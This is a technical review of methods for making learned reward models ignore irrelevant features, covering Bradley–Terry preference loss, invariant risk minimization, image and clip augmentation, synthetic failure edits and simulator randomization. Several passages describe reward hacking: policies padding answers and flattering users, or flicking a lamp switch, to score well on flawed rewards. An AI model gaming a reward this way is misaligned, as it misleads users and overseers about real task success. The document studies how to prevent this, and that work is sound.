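# Training reward models to ignore irrelevant features by augmentation, randomization and invariant risk objectives

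## Learned rewards and the features they should ignore

A reward model is a learned function that gives a numerical score to a state, a video clip or a written answer. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning, where a policy (the program that picks a robot's movements or a chatbot's words) makes many attempts and training shifts it toward whatever scored well. Developers also use reward models to choose the best of several finished attempts. The alternative is to write the reward by hand. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a reward for a robot that has to put a bowl on a plate, with a term for the distance to the target and a success condition such as the bowl resting on the plate with the gripper open. The next task needs new terms, and a task like "give a helpful answer" has no obvious formula.

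A learned reward saves that work, but the model may reward irrelevant features that often accompanied success in its training data, such as a certain lamp, a camera angle or a longer answer. For language models, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, list length and agreement with a user's mistaken claims among the features that reward models wrongly favour. A policy trained on such a reward learns to pad its answers and flatter the user. Several families of training methods try to prevent this, and they differ considerably in how much someone must know beforehand about which features matter.

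### Where the training signal comes from

The simplest training signal is a success label. A person or a simulator marks each clip as a success or a failure, and the model learns to output the probability of success. *Robometer* (2026), a current reward model for robots, outputs such a probability, and its training recipe ends an attempt once the probability exceeds 0.6. Liang and colleagues point out that a model trained this way can reject only the kinds of failure covered by its negative examples. In the *Robometer* experiments, a rival model called RoboReward often gave the maximum score in cluttered scenes when the robot had handled something other than the target bowl.

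Pairwise preferences are the usual signal for language models. A labeller sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn picks into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives from a simple assumption: each item $i$ has a hidden positive strength $p_i$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward, gives for a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$

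$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Training then looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. With $y_w$ for the answer the labeller chose and $y_l$ for the other, it minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

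If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, its probability rises to 88% and the loss drops to 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. For robots, the same formula applies to stretches of behaviour, with the reward summed over the steps of each stretch.

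This loss uses the labeller's choice but not the reason for it. Suppose labellers chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs. A model that has learned nothing else can lower its average loss from 0.693 to 0.673 by adding $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$ to the longer answer's reward, even if no labeller cared about length.

Expert demonstrations are the third source. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recordings of someone doing the task well and infers a reward under which that behaviour would be close to optimal. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, stress that many reward functions fit the same recordings. The standard remedy is to assume that the probability of the expert taking a path rises exponentially with the path's total reward. In large problems, a common approach is to train a classifier to tell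 the expert's steps from those of the policy in training, and to use the classifier's output as the reward. Anything that sets the expert's recordings apart can then raise the reward. Ovinnikov and colleagues add that pooling several experts under a single label makes this problem worse, because the personal habits of whoever contributed the most recordings start to look like part of the goal.

### Invariance and sensitivity

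A task feature is a property of the input that should affect the reward, such as whether a drawer is closed, and a nuisance feature is one that should not, such as the colour of the light. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for text in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. Factuality and relevance determine how good an answer is, while length and formatting only correlate with quality in the data. They assume that the true reward depends only on the first group.

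A person has to decide which features are task features and which are nuisance features, because the data can't determine this. For example, lamp colour is a nuisance feature for closing a drawer but a task feature for turning on the lamp. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the "true" causal relationships their method aims at are those the user believes to be true.

A spurious correlation is an association between a nuisance feature and the training label that may not hold elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls a correlation spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Its example is a classifier that recognizes cows by green pasture and fails on a cow at the beach. The paper also assumes that the data come in groups, called environments, each from one setting or source. An environment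 could be one laboratory, one simulator setting or one demonstrator.

A reward is invariant if it stays the same when only nuisance features change. Wang and colleagues write this as $r(T(z))=r(T(z'))$ for every pair of values $z$ and $z'$ of the nuisance feature, where $T(z)$ is the prompt and answer as they would have been if the feature had the value $z$. If the nuisance feature is length, for example, the same answer should get the same score at 50 words as at 100. Applying the definition directly requires a version of the answer that differs only in length, which is hard to produce.

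Besides being invariant to irrelevant features, a reward model needs sensitivity, meaning that the reward changes when a task feature changes. Invariance alone is too easy to get. A reward of 7 for every input is perfectly invariant to light, length, camera angle and anything else, but it is useless because the Bradley–Terry probability is 50% for every pair and all policies are equally good under it. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point about a regression that uses no features.

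A reward model can ignore too much without giving a constant reward, and this is harder to notice. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found that image classifiers trained to keep their answer under small pixel changes also kept it when some of those changes altered what the image showed. A reward model trained to ignore small differences between clips runs the same risk if the difference between a closed drawer and one left open by a centimetre counts as small.

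### The drawer and the lamp

Suppose a robot's reward model must tell from an image whether a drawer is closed, and the images come from three laboratories, A, B and C. In each laboratory, the annotator gets a quarter of the labels wrong, so the drawer's position agrees with the success label 75% of the time. Staff in A mostly photograph the runs marked as successes under a warm lamp and the rest in cold light, and warm light agrees with the success label 90% of the time. This figure is 80% in B, where staff are less consistent, and 10% in C, where they usually do the reverse. Half of all images carry the success label, and mismatches between lighting and label are unrelated to the annotator's mistakes.

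Pooled training minimizes the average error over all the data and ignores which environment they came from. (Its formal name is empirical risk minimization.) With equal amounts of data from A and B, the lamp agrees with the label in 85% of images and the drawer in 75%. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, worked out the best pooled predictor for exactly these numbers. Expressed as a probability of success, its output is:

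| | Warm light | Cold light |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer closed | 94% | 35% |
| Drawer open | 65% | 6% |

The pooled predictor gives the drawer some weight, but when the drawer and lamp disagree, its prediction follows the lamp. An open drawer in warm light therefore scores higher than a closed one in cold light. In A and B, the prediction matches the label 85% of the time, ten percentage points more than a reward based only on the drawer. In C, it matches 10% of the time, while the drawer-only reward still matches 75% of the time. By the squared error that Kamath and colleagues use, the pooled predictor scores 0.985 in C and the drawer-only reward scores 0.375. A useless reward that always predicts zero scores 0.5, which is still better than the pooled predictor in C.

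The pooled reward also did poorly in A and B when measured against the drawer itself instead of the noisy label. It is right for about 68% of those images, while a drawer-only reward would be right for all of them. But on held-out labels from A and B, the pooled reward scores 85% and the drawer-only reward 75%, so anyone who validates on those labels will keep the wrong model.

The arithmetic also holds for trained networks. The example copies a test by Arjovsky and colleagues, which used the shape of handwritten digits where the example uses the drawer, and red or green ink where it uses the lamp. A quarter of the labels were wrong. Colour agreed with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but 10% of the time in the test environment. A network trained on the pooled data from both training environments reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test.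 The same network trained on greyscale images scored 73.5% and 73.0%.

More data from A and B does not help, because the figures in the table are already what pooled training converges to with unlimited data. Changing the mix of the two laboratories does not help either, because the lamp's agreement stays between 80% and 90%, above the drawer's 75%. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about length and flattery in preference data. Liang and colleagues make it about robots, where another thousand successful demonstrations may not move the boundary between success and subtle failure.

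Data from C would help, but the drawer becomes the stronger of the two signals only once C supplies more than about 13% of the images, and the lamp loses its influence entirely only at about 47%. If C is where the robot will be deployed, there may be no data from it yet. Someone might still know that light is irrelevant, or might have recorded which laboratory each image came from. Those records help because the lamp's agreement differs between A and B, while the drawer's does not. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that shuffling the two sets together discards this information, and their own method, invariant risk minimization, uses it.

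### Why a policy makes the error worse

An image classifier makes a given kind of mistake only as often as the inputs that cause it appear. If it misclassifies open drawers in warm light but such images are rare, the mistake is rare too. With a reward model, the policy's behavior affects which inputs are scored, so inputs that cause mistakes can become more common as the policy changes.

Put the lamp switch within the robot's reach and start from an open drawer in cold light, at 6%. Closing the drawer adds about 29 points to the reward. Flicking the switch adds about 60, and it is probably the easier movement to learn. Developers usually restrain a policy with a penalty for departing from its initial behaviour, and the best policy under such a penalty has a known form:

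$$\pi^*(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, $\pi_0$ is the initial policy and $\beta$ is the strength of the restraint. With $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the odds of closing the drawer, relative to leaving everything as it is, by about 18. It multiplies the corresponding odds of switching on the lamp by about 400. A behaviour that the initial policy showed once in a hundred attempts can become the trained policy's most common one.

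In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a drawer-opening policy on a reward model that separated successes from failures well. The policy succeeded more often, but it also opened the wrong drawer more often. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that a changed setting is a more severe problem for the reward model than for the policy. Further training can sometimes repair a policy that fails in a new setting if the reward model still works there, but if the reward model fails, further training pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

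A learned reward that responds to irrelevant features does not always harm the policy trained on it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examined rewards learned in simple grid worlds and Atari games, and found that some computed something quite different from the true reward. In one case, adding a second goal block distorted the learned reward's outputs, but a policy trained on that reward still did the task. A policy depends on which behaviour scores highest, so a reward can have many errors that don't change what the policy does. It is hard to tell from the reward alone whether a given error matters.

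### Two kinds of test

Ranking accuracy on shifted data is the easier test to run. The tester collects pairs in which one item is truly better, in a setting where the nuisance features no longer correlate with success as they did in training, and counts how often the reward model scores the better item higher. Random guessing gets 50%. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) has grid-world tasks suited to this test. In 90% of training cases the goal sits in a particular configuration, such as a target door in the upper wall, while at test time the door can be in any wall.

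The result depends heavily on which pairs are tested. When the drawer reward from the table is used to compare closed drawers with open ones, it ranks 89% of random pairs from A and B correctly, but only 51% of those from C. The same reward ranks every pair correctly, in any laboratory, if the tester happens to match the light within each pair. It gets every pair wrong if the closed drawer is always in cold light and the open one in warm light.

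A reward model can pass a badly chosen ranking test without using any information about the task. One common measure for robot rewards checks whether the score rises with time over a successful demonstration. Liang and colleagues ran a control that ignored the video and reported only elapsed time. It got a perfect 1.000 on this measure, ahead of all the real models they compared. It got zero on a measure of whether the final scores ranked whole attempts by how much of the task they completed. Current models do pick up elapsed time, which is a nuisance feature. On attempts where progress was lost or the task stayed unfinished, nearly two thirds of the models tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task in most cases.

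The retraining test checks whether a learned reward can train a new policy to do the task. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) set out the basic procedure in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. The experimenter freezes the learned reward, trains a new policy on it from a random start, and judges that policy by the true reward. They use a new policy because the original was trained alongside the reward model, and may behave well even if the finished reward could not train another policy to do the task. To test robustness to nuisance features, the experimenter also changes the setting before retraining. Ovinnikov and colleagues, for instance, altered body mass, joint range, motor range and ground friction in simulated walking robots.

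Training a new policy on the learned reward and measuring its performance on the true goal is a more convincing test than ranking accuracy, but it is harder to do. Each reward needs a full run of reinforcement learning, usually several because runs vary, and the test requires access to the true goal, which in practice mostly means a simulator. The result can also depend on the length of the run. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on corrected rewards reached near-optimal performance in three simulated tasks, but in one of them, glucose monitoring, performance fell once the new policy trained for much longer than the run used to correct the reward. Many papers on invariance report only ranking accuracy, and high accuracy is weaker evidence than it appears.

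### Where each method intervenes

Some methods change the training data by adding recoloured images or altered clips with their original labels, randomizing a simulator's lighting and textures, or rewriting answers in a different style while keeping their substance. For preference data, they can also add tie pairs, which are pairs of answers that the model should score equally. In the Bradley–Terry loss, each tie pair has a target preference probability of 50%. All of these methods rely on someone knowing which changes don't affect the correct label.

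Other methods change the representation, the internal summary of the input that the model uses to compute its score. Contrastive losses train the model to give similar representations to observations that should count as the same and dissimilar representations to others. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the representation into a part that should determine the reward and a part that should not, which carries features like length and style.

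The remaining methods leave the examples unchanged and add a penalty to the loss, with a weight $\lambda$ that sets its importance relative to fitting the labels. Wang and colleagues penalize any difference in the distribution of rewards between, say, short and long answers, so the user has to name the feature and measure it. Invariant risk minimization penalizes the use of features whose best use in predicting the labels differs between environments. It requires a record of which environment each example came from instead of a list of nuisance features, and it works only if the relationship between those features and the labels varies across the environments.

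## Training reward models on altered images and clips

The most direct way to train a reward model to ignore a feature is data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of training examples. The developer assumes that the correct label for each copy is known. The usual alterations to images are small shifts, crops, colour changes, added noise and patches that hide part of the scene. Developers can also cut, shorten or reverse clips.

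### One label for many versions of an image

At each training step, the program draws a random transformation $T$, applies it to the image $x$ and keeps the label $y$. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020) shifts the image by up to four pixels in each direction. It pads every side with four pixels, repeating those at the border, and then cuts out a random window of 84 by 84 pixels. For robot camera images, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, randomly change the brightness, contrast and saturation, crop and rotate the picture, and add noise. If there are several cameras, they sometimes drop some of them.

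A reward model can learn from the altered image in two ways, and the loss can combine them:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(r(Tx),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(Tx)-r(x))^2\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. In the first term, the altered image keeps the original's label $y$, and the model has to predict it as well as it would from the original. The second term is a consistency penalty on any difference between the rewards for the two versions. This penalty doesn't depend on the label, so it also works on unlabelled images, which robots produce in large numbers. A constant reward makes the penalty zero, so only the first term keeps the reward sensitive to the task.

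The drawer and lamp example shows how the two terms differ. Suppose $T$ gives every training image from laboratories A and B warm or cold light at random. The lamp then agrees with the label only half the time, and the best prediction is 75% for a closed drawer and 25% for an open one, in either light. Label sharing is enough here. Now suppose half the training images keep their original light. The best prediction for a closed drawer becomes 86% in warm light and 59% in cold. The drawer now affects the prediction more than the lamp does, but the lamp still makes a difference of 27 points, and more data of the same kind won't remove it. The consistency penalty acts on this difference directly, adding about $0.07\lambda$ to the loss for each pair of images that differ only in their light.

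These figures depend on the recoloured images looking real. If recolouring leaves a visible trace, a network can learn to recognize the altered images and keep using the lamp in the others. Unlike label sharing, the penalty prevents this, because it compares each altered image with its own original.

*Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains policies with a method related to the consistency penalty. A second network learns to distinguish the image encoder's representations of mildly and strongly altered images, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable.

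### Alterations that change the correct label

An alteration is safe only if a careful labeller would give the altered image the same label as the original. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* notes that many transformations used in image recognition would change the reward in a reinforcement learning task, and it limits its method to shifts.

Colour changes are harmless for a model that only judges whether a drawer is closed, but many current robot reward models also read an instruction, which may name a colour. One robot task in *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) is to pick up a brown monkey and move it on top of a yellow towel. If $T$ turns the towel blue but the success label stays the same, the model learns to ignore the word "yellow". It may then reward a robot for using the wrong towel.

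Mirror flips do the same to "left" and "right". Suppose the instruction is "drag the circle to the left of the star", and half the attempts succeed while the rest leave the circle on the right. If $T$ mirrors half the images and keeps their labels, the images with the circle on the left will include as many mirrored failures as real successes. The best prediction of success is then 50% for either side, so the reward contains no information about the task. If $T$ mirrors only one image in ten, the damage is milder, and the best predictions are 90% for the left and 10% for the right. Swapping "left" and "right" in the instruction whenever the image is flipped would fix this.

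Cropping an image can remove the evidence needed to judge success. Suppose success means that a bowl rests on a plate and the gripper has let go. A crop that cuts off the gripper makes a released bowl look the same as one the robot is still holding. With label sharing, the model becomes uncertain about the cropped images but can still score the full ones correctly. A consistency penalty makes the scores of full images worse too, because it pulls the reward of each full image toward that of its uninformative crop. The same happens when a patch hides the gripper, or when noise hides a one-centimetre gap at the drawer.

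For a model that reads instructions, the safe alterations differ between examples. A developer who wants to recolour images has to exclude the examples whose instructions mention colours or recolour only the background, which requires knowing where the relevant objects are.

### Evidence from policies and imitation rewards

Much of the evidence for image augmentation comes from policies that learn from camera images while the simulator supplies the true reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020), which used no learned reward, compared several alterations and found that most of the policy's gain came from moving the image around within a larger frame.

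It isn't clear that such gains come from invariance. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) points out that in a popular set of simulated tasks the camera stays fixed relative to the agent, so ignoring shifts has no obvious use. On a running task, training without shifts made no consistent progress, but switching them off after the first 500,000 steps slightly improved performance. The shifts had mainly steadied the early phase of training, in which the policy learns from its own changing estimates of future reward. A reward model that learns from fixed labels has no such phase, so it may gain less from them.

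Adversarial imitation learning offers more relevant evidence because its reward comes from a classifier that separates the expert's steps from the policy's. Żołna and colleagues trained simulated robot arms from 100 human demonstrations per task, with and without altered images. They compared an ordinary classifier with one whose added constraint discourages it from telling expert and policy apart by the first frames of an episode, when neither has done anything useful yet. The scores below are the approximate true returns of the resulting policies, out of a maximum of 200.

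| Task | Classifier | With altered images | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | Ordinary | 165 | 115 |
| Lift a block | Constrained | 155 | 165 |
| Lift a block, two others nearby | Ordinary | 30 | 5 |
| Lift a block, two others nearby | Constrained | 180 | 10 |

Augmentation helped the ordinary classifier on the simple task but did little once there were irrelevant blocks on the table. The classifier had memorized the blocks' starting positions in the 100 demonstrations. Cropping and recolouring don't remove this cue because they leave the blocks in the same places relative to each other. The ordinary classifier also did worse when the expert's gripper had a different colour from the policy's, despite the random changes in brightness and saturation. On the harder lifting task, only augmentation combined with the constraint worked.

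Żołna and colleagues also tested the reward directly by running the classifiers on 25 demonstrations held out of training. The ordinary classifier, trained with augmentation, scored its training demonstrations close to 1 but the held-out ones below 0.5, classifying them as the policy's behavior. The constrained classifier gave both groups similar scores.

Later papers differ on where in the system to augment images. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information* (2023) alters images before an encoder turns them into features, which both the policy and the classifier use. Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2024), in *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning*, extended that system to cases where the expert's videos differ from the robot's view in lighting or background. They alter images when training the encoder,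 but report that altering them when training the classifier lowers performance. This seems to contradict Żołna and colleagues, who call augmentation necessary for the classifier. A likely reason is that Żołna and colleagues' classifier reads raw images and can memorize them, while the later one receives features that omit much of the irrelevant detail.

### Cropping clips in time

In *SURF*, a method for learning robot rewards from preferences, Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) introduced what they describe as the first augmentation designed for reward learning. Given a labelled pair of 60-step clips, the program picks a random length between 45 and 55 steps and cuts a stretch of that length from each clip, choosing each starting point separately at random. The pair keeps its recorded preference, on the assumption that a labeller would not change their mind over a slightly shifted or shortened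 version. The two stretches must be equally long because the Bradley–Terry formula compares summed rewards, so a longer stretch could win simply by having more steps.

*SURF* also trains on unlabelled pairs. The current reward model predicts which of the two full clips is better, and if its confidence exceeds 99% (99.9% in some tasks), the prediction becomes the label for the cropped pair. This works much like a consistency penalty, since the model's prediction for the original pair becomes its target for the cropped pair, but it risks training the model on its own confident mistakes.

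In the experiments, a script that knew the true reward supplied the preferences. On a simulated window-opening task, a policy trained with 400 preferences matched one trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, the method that *SURF* extends, needs about 2,500 preferences to do the same. On a walking task with 100 preferences, cropping and the model's own labels each improved the policy, and the combination did best. Multiplying the robot's state readings by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 helped less than cropping, and adding Gaussian noise to them made the policy worse. When the walking task used camera images instead of state readings, a policy trained with 200 preferences came close to one trained on the true reward.

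Park and colleagues measured all of these gains by the policy's success rate or true return, so the results don't show how much more accurate the reward became. They do show that training needed fewer labels, but because training and testing used the same simulated scenes, the reward could still depend on the lamp.

Cropping a clip in time can also invalidate its label. With these settings, a crop may remove up to 15 steps from the end of a clip, and if the drawer closes in those steps, the crop no longer shows the event that decided the label. On the walking task, *SURF* worked well with a wide range of crop lengths, though the widest range did slightly worse than the second widest. Walking looks much the same at every moment, so cropping is less likely to invalidate labels on this task.

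More recent robot reward models use similar sampling to hide the length of a clip. *Robometer* picks a random start and end and takes eight evenly spaced frames between them, so that the model can't score a recording higher just because it is longer. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, train one of their models to judge which of two frames is closer to the goal, presenting the frames in random order so that the order doesn't reveal the answer.

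Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, instead hide elapsed time through the network's design, by marking only the first frame's position. When they marked every frame, the reward followed successful demonstrations of new tasks more closely, and the rank correlation rose from 0.79 to 0.85. But the reward became worse at ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts, and that correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. They suspect that the model had learned to predict rising rewards regardless of what the video showed.

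### Edits that turn successes into failures

The methods described so far change the input but keep the label. Several robot reward models from 2025 and 2026 also edit successful recordings so that the label changes in a known way. They do this because most large collections of robot recordings consist of successful demonstrations, and a reward model trained only on successes may also give high scores to failures.

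*ReWiND* trains a reward model to output task progress. For a demonstration of $T$ frames, the target at frame $t$ is $t/T$, but if the video doesn't match the instruction, every target is zero. The method also creates artificial failures by video rewinding, which plays a video forward to a random frame $i$ and then appends the preceding frames in reverse order. The target after $k$ reversed frames is $(i-k)/T$. For a 100-frame video played to frame 60 and then reversed for 20 frames, the target rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40. If the robot had just gripped a cup at frame 60, the edited clip looks as if the robot grasped the cup and then dropped it.

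Rewinding assumes that the reversed motion undoes the task. This is true of closing a drawer but not of stirring a pot, which looks about the same in reverse. Zhang and colleagues accept that some rewound clips are physically impossible, but argue that these are harmless because the robot will never produce them. That argument doesn't apply to reversed clips that still appear to show the task being done well, as with stirring.

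Lee and colleagues use two other edits. The first keeps the video and changes the instruction. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, describes a successful clip in detail, and a language model then proposes instructions that the clip satisfies only partly or not at all. For a robot that puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, "place pepper in the shelf" earns partial credit because the robot did move the pepper, while "clean the pot on the stove" earns none. The second edit keeps the instruction and cuts the video off early. They also discard examples whose score, from 1 to 5, doesn't fit a written rubric. The resulting training set has about 45,000 scored episodes.

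These edits teach the reward model to change its score with the instruction and with how far the robot got. They may also weaken some spurious correlations, since the same lamp and camera angle now appear with both high and low scores. But the training doesn't require the score to stay the same when the lamp changes. Cutting videos short can even introduce a new spurious correlation between short clips and low scores, unless frame sampling hides the length.

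*Robometer* learns from pairs of clips and combines several sources of failures: rewound videos, clips of a different task, and real attempts of unequal quality. In half of the different-task pairs, both clips come from the same dataset, so the model can't pick the right one by recognizing the laboratory. This is close to matching the light within each pair of drawer images, and it targets a nuisance feature more directly than the other edits here.

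All three papers report how leaving out an edit affected the reward model itself. The first two measures in the table are correlations between the model's ranking of attempts and the true ranking, so higher is better. The third is the average error on the five-point scale, so lower is better.

| Model | Edit left out | Measure | With the edit | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Rewinding | Ranking, new tasks | 0.82 | 0.56 |
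| *Robometer* | Rewinding | Ranking, new scenes | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| *Robometer* | Clips of other tasks | Ranking, new scenes | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Lee and colleagues | Shortened clips | Error | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| Lee and colleagues | Shortened clips and changed instructions | Error | 0.85 | 1.45 |

Rewinding had the largest effect of the three *Robometer* strategies. The scenes in that test come from three institutions and include robots and camera angles that were new to the model, so the result is some evidence about robustness. But the scenes differ in many ways at once, so it's unclear which nuisance features the model has learned to ignore.

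In *RoboReward*, the 4-billion-parameter model had an average error of 1.03 before any reward training. Training it without the artificial failures, on mostly successful episodes, raised the error to 1.45. However, most of the benchmark's datasets originally contained only successful demonstrations, so their failures were made with the same editing procedure as the training data, and people checked the labels. Only RoboArena, which has 1,000 episodes from real policy evaluations, contains naturally occurring failures. On RoboArena, the error was 0.81 when the training data included the edits and 0.80 when it didn't. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's own failures are too narrow to train a general model, which is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't show that the edits improve the scoring of natural failures on other robots.

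The larger *RoboReward* model, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest error of the 22 models in the January 2026 comparison, at 0.67. The same model had an error of 0.89 before reward training, and GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.69. The *RoboReward* model's accuracy varied greatly between settings, with an error of 1.39 on recordings from one two-armed robot.

Lee and colleagues then used the 8-billion-parameter model to train policies on a real robot arm. Success rose from 5% to 50% at moving the monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer, compared with 75% and 90% when a person gave the rewards. These figures are based on 20 trials per task. In a different setup, with a bowl in a cluttered scene, training on *Robometer*'s reward raised a policy's success from 20% to 85%, while training on *RoboReward*'s reward raised it to 55%. *ReWiND* raised average success on five two-armed tasks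 from 12% to 68% in about an hour of practice, with a person signalling when the robot had succeeded.

These results all measure policies, and the competing reward models also differ in training data and architecture, so the gains can't be credited to the edits alone. There is some evidence that a more accurate reward model produces a better policy. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts and the success of the policy trained with it. Those attempts came from the same simulated tasks as the training data, so the lighting and camera introduced no new sources of error.

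## Randomizing a simulator so that a reward works on real images

Domain randomization means varying a simulator's appearance or physics at random during training, so that reality resembles one more variation. A simulator renders every image from a full description of the scene, so a developer can move the shadows or shift the camera, whereas editing finished photographs can change their colours but can't make these other changes.

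Let $s$ be the true state of the scene, including the exact position of the drawer, and let $R(s)$ be the true reward, which a short program computes from $s$. The program is no use on a real robot, which has a camera but no list of exact positions. In the simulator, it can label any number of training images. Let $\xi$ stand for a random choice of textures, lamps and camera, and $o(s,\xi)$ for the resulting image. The reward model $r$ sees only the image, and training minimizes

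$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\xi}\big[\ell\big(r(o(s,\xi)),R(s)\big)\big].$$

In the drawer example, this removes both faults in the data from laboratories A and B. The lamp no longer correlates with the label, and no annotator gets a quarter of the labels wrong, so the best prediction for a closed drawer is 100% in either light. But this is only true of simulated images, which look different from real ones.

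The method goes back to *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), in which Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained networks to locate geometric objects on a table. They randomized the simulator's lights, camera, clutter and all textures, using unrealistic flat colours, gradients and checker patterns. On real webcam images, the average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of these detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 cluttered trials. An error of 1.5 cm is small enough for grasping, but a reward model with the same error could not distinguish a closed drawer from one left open by a centimetre.

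### Two renderings of one state

A simulator can render the same state twice, with different lights and textures, and everything relevant to the task is then identical in both images. Photographs rarely provide such pairs, because someone would have to change the lamp without disturbing anything else. With exact pairs, the consistency penalty compares two renderings of one state instead of a photograph and its altered copy:

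$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s,\xi,\xi'}\big[\big(r(o(s,\xi))-r(o(s,\xi'))\big)^2\big].$$

Plain averaging over $\xi$ already discourages such differences to some extent. If $\ell$ is the squared error, the average loss for a state splits into two parts, where $\bar r(s)$ is the model's mean reward over all appearances:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[(r-R)^2\big]=(\bar r-R)^2+\mathrm{Var}_{\xi}(r).$$

The penalty equals $2\lambda$ times the same variance, so it raises the weight on the variance from 1 to $1+2\lambda$. Suppose one model scores a closed drawer at 0.8 in both lights, and another scores it at 1.0 in warm light and 0.72 in cold. Their average losses are both about 0.04, but the penalty favours the first, because a robot trained on the second can gain 0.28 by switching on the lamp. If every image shows enough to determine the reward, a model with unlimited data and capacity would reach zero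 loss with or without the penalty, so the penalty matters most when training falls short of that.

*Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (Slaoui, Clements and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches on policies. One agent trained on randomly coloured backgrounds. Another trained only on a white background, with a penalty whenever its internal features for a white image differed from those for a recoloured version. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the randomized agent learned more slowly than the penalized one when the colours came from an eighth of the full range. When they came from half the range, it also ended up with a worse score. The penalized agent learned equally well in both cases. In a car-racing game with backgrounds from the whole range, the randomized agent failed to learn, while the penalized agent drove well on both the original and recoloured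 backgrounds. A larger penalty weight gave better scores on new colours.

As with image shifts, a reward model may gain less than these agents did, because it trains on fixed labels.

Slaoui and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a policy's expected return $\eta$ can differ between two appearances $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$:

$$|\eta_1-\eta_2|\le\frac{2\,r_{\max}K}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\lVert\phi_1-\phi_2\rVert_\infty.$$

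Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards, and $K$ measures how strongly the policy's action probabilities respond to a change in appearance. The bound assumes that $K$ is finite and that the physics and the true reward stay the same. It is loose for long tasks. With $\gamma=0.99$, returns can never differ by more than $200\,r_{\max}$, so the bound adds information only if the change in appearance shifts the action probabilities by less than one percentage point. A policy that ignores its input also satisfies the bound, with $K=0$.

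*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, describes another use of pairs, a system called RCAN that translates randomized images into one standard simulated appearance. RCAN trains on pairs that contain a random rendering and the standard rendering of the same state. At deployment, it converts real camera images to the standard appearance before they reach the policy. A robot using RCAN grasped real objects in 70% of attempts without any real training data, and in 91% after 5,000 real grasps. A reward model could also take the translated images as input, but it couldn't detect the translator's mistakes, such as drawing an almost closed drawer as closed.

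### What to randomize

Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, argue that a random change is valid if it doesn't alter the reward or the dynamics (how actions change the state). Valid changes don't have to look realistic, but they should cover the properties that vary in reality.

They support this with a theorem. The variables that directly cause the reward can be identified if the state consists of separate variables with a linear relationship to the reward and Gaussian noise, and if the training data include a deliberate change to each variable. These assumptions don't fit camera images well, since pixels are not such variables. In practice, training gives no assurance about a property that nobody varied. A valid change may also fail to help. Recolouring the backgrounds in the car-racing game left the reward and the dynamics alone,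 but the agent trained on them learned nothing useful.

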